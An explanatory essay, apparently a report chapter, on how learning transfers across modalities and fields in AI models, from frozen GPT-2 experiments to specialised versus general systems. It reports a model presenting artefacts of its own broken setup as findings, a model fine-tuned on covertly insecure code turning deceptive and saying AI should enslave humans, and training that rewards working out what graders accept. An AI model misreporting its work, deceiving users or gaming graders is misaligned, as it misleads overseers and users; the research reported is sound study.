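Some transfer between pictures and words is unsurprising, because captions and web pages connect them. Transfer to data with no such connection to text is a harder test. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on seven tasks, including recalling strings of bits, classifying pictures and predicting how proteins fold. They froze its main layers and trained only small parts such as the input and output layers, in one case less than 0.1% of the network.

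The frozen network did about as well as networks trained fully on each task. On protein folding it got 12.7% right, compared with 9% for a fully trained transformer. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that language training produces computation that works on any modality.

*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that the comparison depended on the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. Lu and colleagues had reported a single rate for almost all their tasks, and it was close to the point at which training a full network breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues tried a wide range of rates on four of the tasks and used the best for each network. They also fixed a fault in the data for ListOps, a task of evaluating nested operations on numbers. The fault had cut off long problems, making them impossible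 to solve.

| Network | ListOps | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained, starting from text | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

The frozen language model did worse than full training on every task, which refutes the strongest claim. But text pretraining helped the frozen network on all four tasks. It also helped the fully trained network on two of them, particularly when the network received photographs one pixel at a time. On the other two, full training eliminated the advantage. Some learning from text therefore carried over to pictures without captions, which is far transfer by most standards.

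### When modalities compete

Training on two kinds of data can also make a network worse at both. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues ran over 250 experiments to predict when this happens (*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, 2023). They used seven kinds of data: text, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech, computer code and molecules. They counted two datasets as different modalities if a network trained on one was much worse at predicting the other, so code and molecules count as modalities too.

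They measured loss, the network's error in predicting the next token. For a network with N parameters and datasets D_i and D_j, their law is:

`L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] / 2 - C + A / N^α + B / (D_i + D_j)^β`

The bracketed term is the average loss of two separate networks, one for each modality. C is the most that training one network on both modalities can reduce that loss. The last two terms measure competition between the modalities, which shrinks as the network and the data grow. Suppose the separate networks have losses of 3.0 and 2.6, an average of 2.8, and C is 0.2. If competition adds 0.3, the joint network's loss is 2.9, so separate networks would be better. If a larger network reduces competition to 0.1, the joint loss falls to 2.7, so training on both modalities together helps.

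For speech and text, the fitted law predicted that reaching the crossover with the least compute would take a network of about 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. After making this forecast about transfer, the researchers trained a network slightly beyond that point, with 30 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed separate networks. The scale required may help explain why earlier attempts to combine modalities disappointed, since Gato and the 2017 model were both small by later standards.

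The law is of limited use for judging generality because the researchers checked the crossover in a large run for only one pair of modalities, and because an average loss does not show whether speech helped text or text helped speech. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* points out that several other studies added plain text to captioned images, which reduced the share of captioned data but increased the total amount of data, so they could not separate the effects of the two changes.

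### Whether models converge on one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a deeper reason for expecting transfer. It argued that images and text both come from the same world, so networks trained on either should develop more similar internal representations as they grow and learn more tasks. These representations should approach a shared statistical model of reality.

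Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

To test the idea, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then used a language model to find the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. If three of the ten captions belonged to three of the ten images, the score was 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores, but the highest was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

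Their mathematical argument also assumes that each modality records everything about an event. They acknowledged that this is false, since no picture can convey a belief in freedom of speech.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argued that 1,024 images were too few. In such a small set, two models may choose the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. In a larger set, a vision model might match a photo of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make. With 15 million images, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in larger sets. Agreement between images and text remained stable only when the nearest 1% of the set counted as neighbours. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories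 but arrange the details within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also checked the trend with 55 language models. As recent models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge, they did not become more like vision models. The trend partly continued on two other measures of language ability, including HellaSwag, so the result depends on the measure.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raised a separate problem, that larger models can get higher similarity scores for statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the trend disappeared from measures that compare whole representations, but it remained in measures that compare neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) infers from their results that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they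 are. Koepke and colleagues are not reassured by the remaining trend, because comparing ten neighbours in a set of about 1,000 is already coarse.

Philosophical critics have questioned what the agreement means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different modalities align, but argues that representations cannot converge on the world's events, because those events are not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. Chance alone does not explain the agreement, since Koepke and colleagues found that correcting for chance changes the scores by less than 0.01.

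Engineers can add a modality to a language model without full convergence between the models' representations. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a single linear mapping connected a vision network to a language model well enough to caption images and answer questions about them. The two models may only need to share broad categories for this to work.

### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

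Huh and colleagues reasoned that if the convergence hypothesis is right and all modalities lead to the same representation, training on images should improve a language model and training on text should improve a vision model. They cited a 2023 OpenAI report that training on images had improved performance on text.

Experiments in 2026 found a strong effect in only one direction, from language to vision. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens of visual data plus zero to 200 billion tokens of language. Adding more language improved every measured kind of visual understanding, with especially large relative gains in reading text and charts and in answering questions that need knowledge. It also reduced the models' error in generating images without a text prompt. Better understanding of prompts cannot explain that gain,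 so it is good evidence of transfer to vision itself. But the largest mixture contained five times as much data as the visual data alone, and the extra training may account for part of the improvement.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also reports that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved image generation. Visual data had little effect on language performance, but models pretrained on both text and visual data answered questions about pictures better than models pretrained only on text, even after both were fine-tuned on such questions.

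This asymmetry counts against the prediction that a text-only system would stall on written tasks until it gained another sense. If a lack of vision had been holding such systems back, adding it should have improved their language substantially. A defender of the older view could answer, probably correctly, that a language model benefits from senses indirectly because people with eyes and ears wrote the text. This may be why text works so well. But Voss and others had expected the machine itself to need senses, and it mostly did not need them for written tasks.

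### Robots that use a language model

Robot control is a better case for transfer, because robot data are scarce. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) connected Google's language model PaLM to images and other sensor readings from robots. An encoder turns each observation into vectors of the same size as those for words, and the language model processes both kinds together. The largest version had 562 billion parameters.

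PaLM-E outputs text. If someone spills a drink and asks for help, PaLM-E might write a plan to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it over and put it down. A separate program, trained to carry out a small set of simple instructions, then moves the robot. PaLM-E receives new images as the robot works and can change the plan if a step fails.

The clearest test of transfer used two planning tasks that involved picking up and stacking objects, with only 320 training examples for each. A version of the model trained only on data from the robot being tested succeeded 30.6% and 32.9% of the time. Adding data from other robots and a large collection of web images and text raised success to 74.1% and 74.6%. Both versions used the same frozen language model, so the improvement came from the added data. The experiment did not separate the effect of the other robots' data from that of the web data, so it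 does not establish transfer between robot bodies.

A specialised design did even better. Driess and colleagues gave the language model a representation that divided the scene into three-dimensional objects, and it reached 82.5% and 76.2% without the large mixture of data. Building the division into objects into the design helped at least as much here as training on broad data.

Training on robot data and images could also make the language model worse at language when the researchers let its weights change. The smallest version lost 87.3% of its language-generation performance, but the largest lost only 3.9%. Aghajanyan and colleagues had similarly found that competition between modalities weakened as networks grew.

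Gato controlled a robot arm's movements directly. After it had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it to stack blue on green, using 500 demonstrations that took under three hours to record. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. This was near transfer, since Gato's earlier training included about 15,000 episodes of the real arm stacking blocks and hundreds of thousands in simulation.

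Physical skill lagged well behind reasoning in these systems. PaLM-E could do arithmetic from a photograph of a handwritten sum and plan a series of kitchen tasks, but it relied on another program to move the robot arm. Gato controlled the arm itself, but even after training it failed to stack one block on another in two of every five attempts. These results date from 2022 and 2023, so they are better evidence of the order in which abilities arrived than of what robots can do in 2026. That order is the reverse of the one seen in childhood, and it fits Moravec's observation.

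It is not settled why movement was harder. Moravec pointed to its long evolution in animals, while Huh and colleagues point to a shortage of varied training data, because robots are expensive and slow. The cause matters for forecasting. A shortage of data could end quickly if robots became cheap and common, but if movement is hard in itself, progress might be slow even with plenty of data.

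## Uneven abilities and the limits of transfer in general models, 2023 to 2026

The gap between reasoning and movement might exist only because language models lack bodies and robot data. But the prediction that general systems would have fairly even abilities also applies to work that people do entirely at a keyboard. GPT-4 and its successors were trained on text about nearly every kind of office work, yet they did some of it very well and some of it badly, even when people found the tasks about equally hard.

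### The jagged frontier experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe a boundary between tasks where GPT-4 improved the consultants' work and tasks where it made the work worse. They call the boundary jagged because tasks that seem similarly difficult to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it.

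Each consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to prompt it. About half the consultants worked on 18 short tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts.

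The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions and all the material, it reached the wrong conclusion.

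| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: time to reach the last one | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

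The two groups with AI completed 12.2% more shoe tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32% higher. The quality gain was smaller when design students with experience of footwear rated the creativity of the shoe ideas, at 14% with the prompting advice and 11.7% without it.

On the brand task, consultants who used GPT-4 recommended the correct brand less often, by an average of 19 percentage points. Yet graders who did not know the right answer found their arguments more coherent, even when they chose the wrong brand. The task required both presenting an argument, which GPT-4 did well, and combining the spreadsheet with the interviews, which it did badly, so a reader who judged the analysis by its writing would have trusted it too much.

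The experiment shows that researchers could find realistic consulting work that most consultants got right by themselves and that GPT-4 got wrong, at a time when it could already do much of the rest of their job. It cannot show how common such failures were. Dell’Acqua and colleagues designed the brand task to be hard for GPT-4 and adjusted it through several rounds of pretesting. They had only one task of this kind, against 18 that suited the model. They also measured people working with GPT-4, so some of the errors came from consultants who relied on it too much.

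### The unevenness of models in 2026

Models improved greatly over the next three years, but their abilities remained uneven. In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted that leading systems had answered questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level but had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. Small children can count objects, so these systems combined expert success with childish failure, which the prediction of even abilities had ruled out.

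Later models make fewer mistakes of that sort. Ethan Mollick, who helped run the consultant experiment, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its November release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he found that basic mistakes and invented facts were no longer the main weakness, which made the unevenness hard to pin down. The remaining gaps are in taste and judgment.

Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate, in an engaging form, a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, with notes from his published scholarship. Mollick found no major errors in it, but the first version was a dreary fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It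 fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model or the vague request. A human designer might also have misjudged what "fun" meant to this client. The last failure is more telling because the model had access to Auden's scholarship and used it elsewhere on the site.

Benchmarks show a similar pattern, though percentages on different tests are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. It also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, at about 40 minutes per task.

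### Epoch's tests on its own work

Many benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to avoid both problems by giving models tasks from its own staff's work. The round published in October 2026 used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

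*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well AI models did Epoch's work, graded by the same criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

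GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small experiment on other language models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Running the experiment took considerable technical skill, but a competent researcher would have suspected the setup before announcing the result.

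In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking themselves.

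Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but they roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. If a single general ability determined performance on every task, models with the same index score should do about equally well on new tasks. The 17-point gap suggests that they don't, although a small set of tasks from one employer is weak evidence about office work as a whole.

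In other comparisons of the same companies' models, the rankings also depend on the kind of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite poor results in software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expected the most advanced models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, so a different selection could have produced a different winner.

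Epoch found that no model met the standard on any task, but this understates the models' abilities. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If a test's organisers drop tasks once a model can do them, models will always seem to fail at everything that remains.

The Remote Labor Index, which measures whether AI systems can complete online freelance projects from start to finish, gives a better idea of the rate of progress. Its projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the July result, and GPT-5.5, tested at the same time, scored 6.3%. Models were therefore improving very quickly at this work, but the best one in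 July still failed at about five projects in six.

### Transfer from training in mathematics

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, may partly explain this unevenness. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from this stage. Developers have concentrated much of it on mathematics and code because a computer can check a numerical answer or run a program, while there is no automatic test for whether a website looks dull. Unless skill in mathematics spreads to other tasks, each round of post-training with this emphasis would make models' abilities more uneven.

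In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, scientific questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains into other areas.

The researchers measured this by dividing a model's relative improvement in another area by its relative improvement in mathematics. For example, if a model's mathematics scores rise by 20% and its coding scores by 10%, half the gain transferred. A negative figure means the model got worse in the other area. Like the transfer ratio from DARPA's program, the measure compares a system with an earlier version of itself that lacks the relevant training.

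These models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, only on mathematics. Some copies learned to reproduce worked solutions one token at a time (supervised fine-tuning). Others generated their own solutions and received a reward for correct answers (reinforcement learning).

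Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model in other areas too, while supervised fine-tuning often made it lose general abilities. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

Supervised fine-tuning reduces a model's general ability more than reinforcement learning does, probably because it pushes the model towards somebody else's way of writing at every token, including tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model already sometimes produces, so it changes less of the model's existing behaviour. The loss resembles the forgetting that occurred when researchers trained one network on several Atari games in turn.

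The training method therefore matters as much as the subject. Two developers could train models on the same mathematics problems by different methods, and only one might see improvement on other tasks. But the controlled result comes from one fairly small model that already had extensive pretraining, and it does not show that any amount of mathematics training would teach a model to design a good chart.

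### Which fields need their own data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between more fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled 92,000 problems with answers that software could check, from six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Simulation problems include predicting a program's output without running it. They then used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen models on different parts of this collection.

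Of the six fields, mathematics, code and science improved easily when the researchers trained a model on other fields. Logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only when the training included problems from the same field.

Cheng and colleagues link this difference to pretraining. The web contains huge amounts of mathematics, code and science, so a pretrained model probably already has many of the skills these subjects require, and practice at any kind of careful reasoning helps it use them. The model has seen far fewer logic puzzles and simulation problems, so reinforcement learning has to build those skills as well as bring them out, which requires suitable practice.

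The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because the researchers did not vary what the models had seen in pretraining. Logic puzzles may also differ from mathematics problems in other ways that hinder transfer. A stronger test would be to pretrain two models, one with many logic puzzles and one with few, and then give both the same reinforcement learning on mathematics.

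The results fit those of Huan and colleagues better than they may seem. Coding and scientific questions, two of the areas where Huan's team looked for benefits from mathematics training, are among those that gain easily from training on other fields. If the team had tested only logic puzzles and tables, they might have concluded that mathematics training transfers poorly whatever the method.

Fields that need their own training data can still share one network. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on all six fields. Across 17 tests, the smaller model beat the best comparable open model by 7.9%, and the larger did so by 6.7%. A pretrained language model can apparently learn several kinds of reasoning with less interference than occurred in the Atari networks, but developers still have to supply the training data.

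### Insecure code and harmful conversation

Developers usually want transfer, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that nobody wanted. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, never mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or the future of AI.

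The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or acted deceptively. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a broader set, and most of the model's answers were still harmless. Even so, training on a few thousand examples of one kind of coding had changed how the model behaved on other subjects.

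Two comparisons help to show what spread. Training on secure code did not have the effect, so fine-tuning on programming alone was not the cause. Training on insecure code also did not have the effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The code in those examples had the same sort of flaws as the code in the original ones, but in the original ones the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user.

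The model therefore seems to have learned both how to write such code and what kind of assistant would write it. Pretraining on human text would have connected hidden sabotage with other kinds of malice, because people who secretly sabotage others are often malicious in other ways, in stories and in life. Fine-tuning on one sign of a malicious character could then bring out the rest. This is an interpretation, but it explains the security class result better than the idea that flawed code is harmful in itself.

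This looks like far transfer by the definitions used for the DARPA experiments. A Python function and a conversation about the purpose of humans have almost nothing in common on the surface, and the comparison with the original model shows that the coding examples caused the change. However, a tendency transferred rather than a skill. The model did not become better at conversation, and a user would regard the effect as negative transfer.

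The finding is difficult for both sides of the interpolation dispute. Critics who say that language models cannot generalise far from their training examples have to explain why training on insecure code changed a model's answers about human beings. Defenders cannot treat the result as simple proof of deeper understanding, because the model generalised in a direction that its trainers did not intend and most people would find bizarre. The finding also means that training a general model on a narrow task may have broad effects, whereas the effects of training a chess program could safely be assumed to be narrow.

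### Why varied training favours general strategies

Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code gave fewer harmful answers when the training set had only 500 different examples, repeated to keep the amount of training the same. A model can fit a few repeated examples by learning their details, but with a large and varied set it is more likely to learn what the examples have in common.

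A similar principle may apply to reinforcement learning, where a model trains in environments. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish an environment, which determines what an agent can do and the results of its actions, from a task, which adds a goal and a reward. A web browser is one environment that can contain many tasks.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during this kind of training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments.

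A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes. If all of them take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward in every episode, as can a strategy that works anywhere. If the developer divides the episodes equally among 100 environments, each local trick can earn a reward in only 100 episodes, while the general strategy can still earn one in all 10,000. Training then strengthens the general strategy far more than any single trick.

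This gives developers who want broad ability a reason to vary the training. Breaking a problem into steps and checking the result would both work in many environments. But the framework's example of a strategy that spreads is seeking reward itself, which in practice could mean working out what the grader will accept. A model that relied on this would do well wherever there was a grader, but it might do much worse on work such as Epoch's research tasks, where part of the job is to decide what counts as a good result.

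Varied training could therefore make a model broader but still uneven. It would reduce the differences between graded fields but leave a gap between those fields and work that is hard to grade. Epoch's contrast between clearly defined and open-ended tasks fits this possibility, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as that open-ended tasks are harder for everyone or that pretraining data contains fewer records of how people make the judgments these tasks require.

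### Whether the system or its training data is general

In these studies, the learning that transfers most readily affects how a model approaches almost any task. Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to strengthen reasoning habits that also help with science and code, and training on insecure code changed the assistant's character. A model can apply such habits as soon as it has them, but they are not enough for it to work out what Epoch's designers consider a clean chart or to become fluent at a type of puzzle it has hardly ever seen. Those skills depend on particular experience and have transferred much less.

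This supports critics who say people mistake the breadth of a model's training data for generality in the model. Cheng and colleagues found that the fields that benefited from training in other fields were those with plenty of pretraining data. Mollick similarly remarks that code and video creation are areas AI developers have focused on, and Fable 5.2 excelled at both.

But training data cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this existed. The model read the code of the two applications that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. Its training must have included a great deal of code, and probably many simple games, but it had to combine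 those skills on a device it had most likely never practised with.

A current model is a general system across the wide range of tasks its training covers, since one network can combine familiar skills in new ways without retraining. For a field like logic puzzles in Cheng's experiment, it is closer to what DQN was for Atari games, a general method that can learn the tasks if someone trains it on them. Unlike DQN, the same network can keep what it learned before, which makes each new field look like a natural extension of the model.

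When a new model can do something its predecessor could not, it is hard to tell from outside the company whether the model generalises better or the company added training for that kind of work. To find out, the company would have to deliberately leave a field out of training and test each new model on it, as Misra and Mahowald did with grammatical constructions in much smaller models.

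## Specialised systems compared with general models, 2019 to 2026

If a general model needs training in each new field anyway, a developer might do just as well by building a separate system for each. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI to develop in roughly this way. His book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), came out a month before OpenAI introduced GPT-2.

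### Drexler's services model

Drexler started from the tasks people want done, and described AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. Once the collection could take on any task, including building any missing service, it would amount to general AI, even if every component was fairly narrow. Many writers on advanced AI had instead pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself.

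Drexler imagined a map of all possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. Each service would cover part of the map, and software would send each request to the nearest suitable service. It could find that service by comparing embeddings, much as CLIP later matched images with captions. If no existing service covered a request, a slower and more expensive service would train a new system to handle it.

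Drexler saw little to gain from training one network to drive, hold conversations and do AI research, because researchers were struggling to get learning to transfer even between similar games. Engineers can also train and test separate, narrow components more thoroughly, and many systems can share them. A car's training data contains few examples of children chasing balls into the road, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds and help the car anticipate it.

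The components were to have narrow tasks but could have broad knowledge. Drexler thought a translation service, for example, could benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. He accepted that people could build general agents, but expected them to be harder to build, to arrive after high-level services and to add little.

The argument implies that a system built for one field should usually beat one built for everything, and that broad products should consist of separately developed parts. It contains no scores or dates to check.

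### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a specialised language model with about 50 billion parameters, which the financial data company Bloomberg trained on a mixture of financial and general text. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) puts the financial text at 363 billion tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month *BloombergGPT* appeared.

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared three models on each of five tests: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the best small model trained for that test alone. The first four scores below are F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, and the last is accuracy.

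| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether financial news is positive or negative | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judge the attitude towards a particular subject | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classify headlines about commodity prices | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Find names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answer a series of questions about financial reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

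GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons, with the widest margins on news sentiment and on the questions, which require calculation. Bloomberg's financial data probably did help its model, since OPT, a general model of similar size from the previous generation, scored only 51.6 on the second task and 27.9 on the last. GPT-4's better general training seems to have outweighed that advantage.

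The comparison is not controlled. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or its training data, which may have included some of the test material.

The small models did far better than both on headlines and names, but their advantage could depend heavily on their training data. The name-finding program scored 82.7 when trained on similar financial agreements, while the same kind of program scored 17.2 when trained on a general collection of text.

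Later tests show the same pattern. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 28,860 questions, mostly from real users of a financial platform. GPT-5 got 61.5% right and the best finance-specific model 35.7%, while two human experts averaged 84.8%. The finance model also scored below Qwen3-32B, a general model with the same number of parameters, which got 41.3%. Guo and colleagues blame the finance models' training data for covering too little of what customers ask.

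*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) separates the effect of specialisation from that of the underlying model. Financial training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score for finding errors in financial documents, but only to 15.81%. A newer general model with 8 billion parameters scored 39.99%. Switching to a newer general model can therefore work better than specialising an older one.

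The general models had more trouble with investing. Guo and colleagues gave six of them simulated money and live market data, and let them trade every hour. Five lost between 2% and 14% while a fund that tracks the American stock market gained about 6%. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, gained 47%, but at one point its holdings had fallen 53% from their peak. Luck has a large effect over a single period, so the ranking of the models means little. A simple rule that divided the money equally among the shares and rebalanced it every quarter gained 33%, more than five of the six models, and its largest fall was 9%.

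### Hand-built strategies in programming contests

OpenAI compared its own specialised and general systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It had first trained a general model, o1, to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning. It then built a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students.

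OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training on difficult programming problems and added software to choose which of its programs to submit. The software split each problem into its separately marked parts, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each part. The model also wrote test inputs. The software grouped programs that gave identical outputs on these inputs, ranked the groups partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. Engineers had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier years.

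The later model o3 had none of this machinery. Ratings on CodeForces, a site that hosts programming contests, show what each step added.

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection software | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for competitive programming, had a Codeforces rating 541 points higher than o1's. About three-quarters of that gain came from the software that selected which solutions to submit. The next general model, o3, then beat o1-ioi by another 510 points. On the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

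During training, o3 developed its own method for checking a fast program before submitting it. It wrote a second program that was slow but simple and easy to get right, then compared the two programs' outputs. This replaced part of what OpenAI's engineers had built by hand.

OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning than the specialised system, so the two did not have equal resources. OpenAI also tested o3 on the Olympiad problems after the contest, using a version with newer training data, though that data predated the contest. The general model still overtook the specialised one within months. OpenAI did not report o3's score with the hand-built selection software added, so the comparison does not show whether that software was still useful.

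Developers have continued to build specialised systems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and a procedure for refining answers that its developers tailored to the 2026 Olympiad, using the 2025 problems to choose the adaptations. A team that wants the highest score this year may not be able to wait for the next general model.

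### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets six problems worth seven points each. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's general learning method to search for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the two systems solved four problems for 28 points, which is silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems ran for two to three days.

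A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold. It read the official problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' 4.5-hour limit. An OpenAI model also scored 35. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reports that both companies used general-purpose reasoning models.

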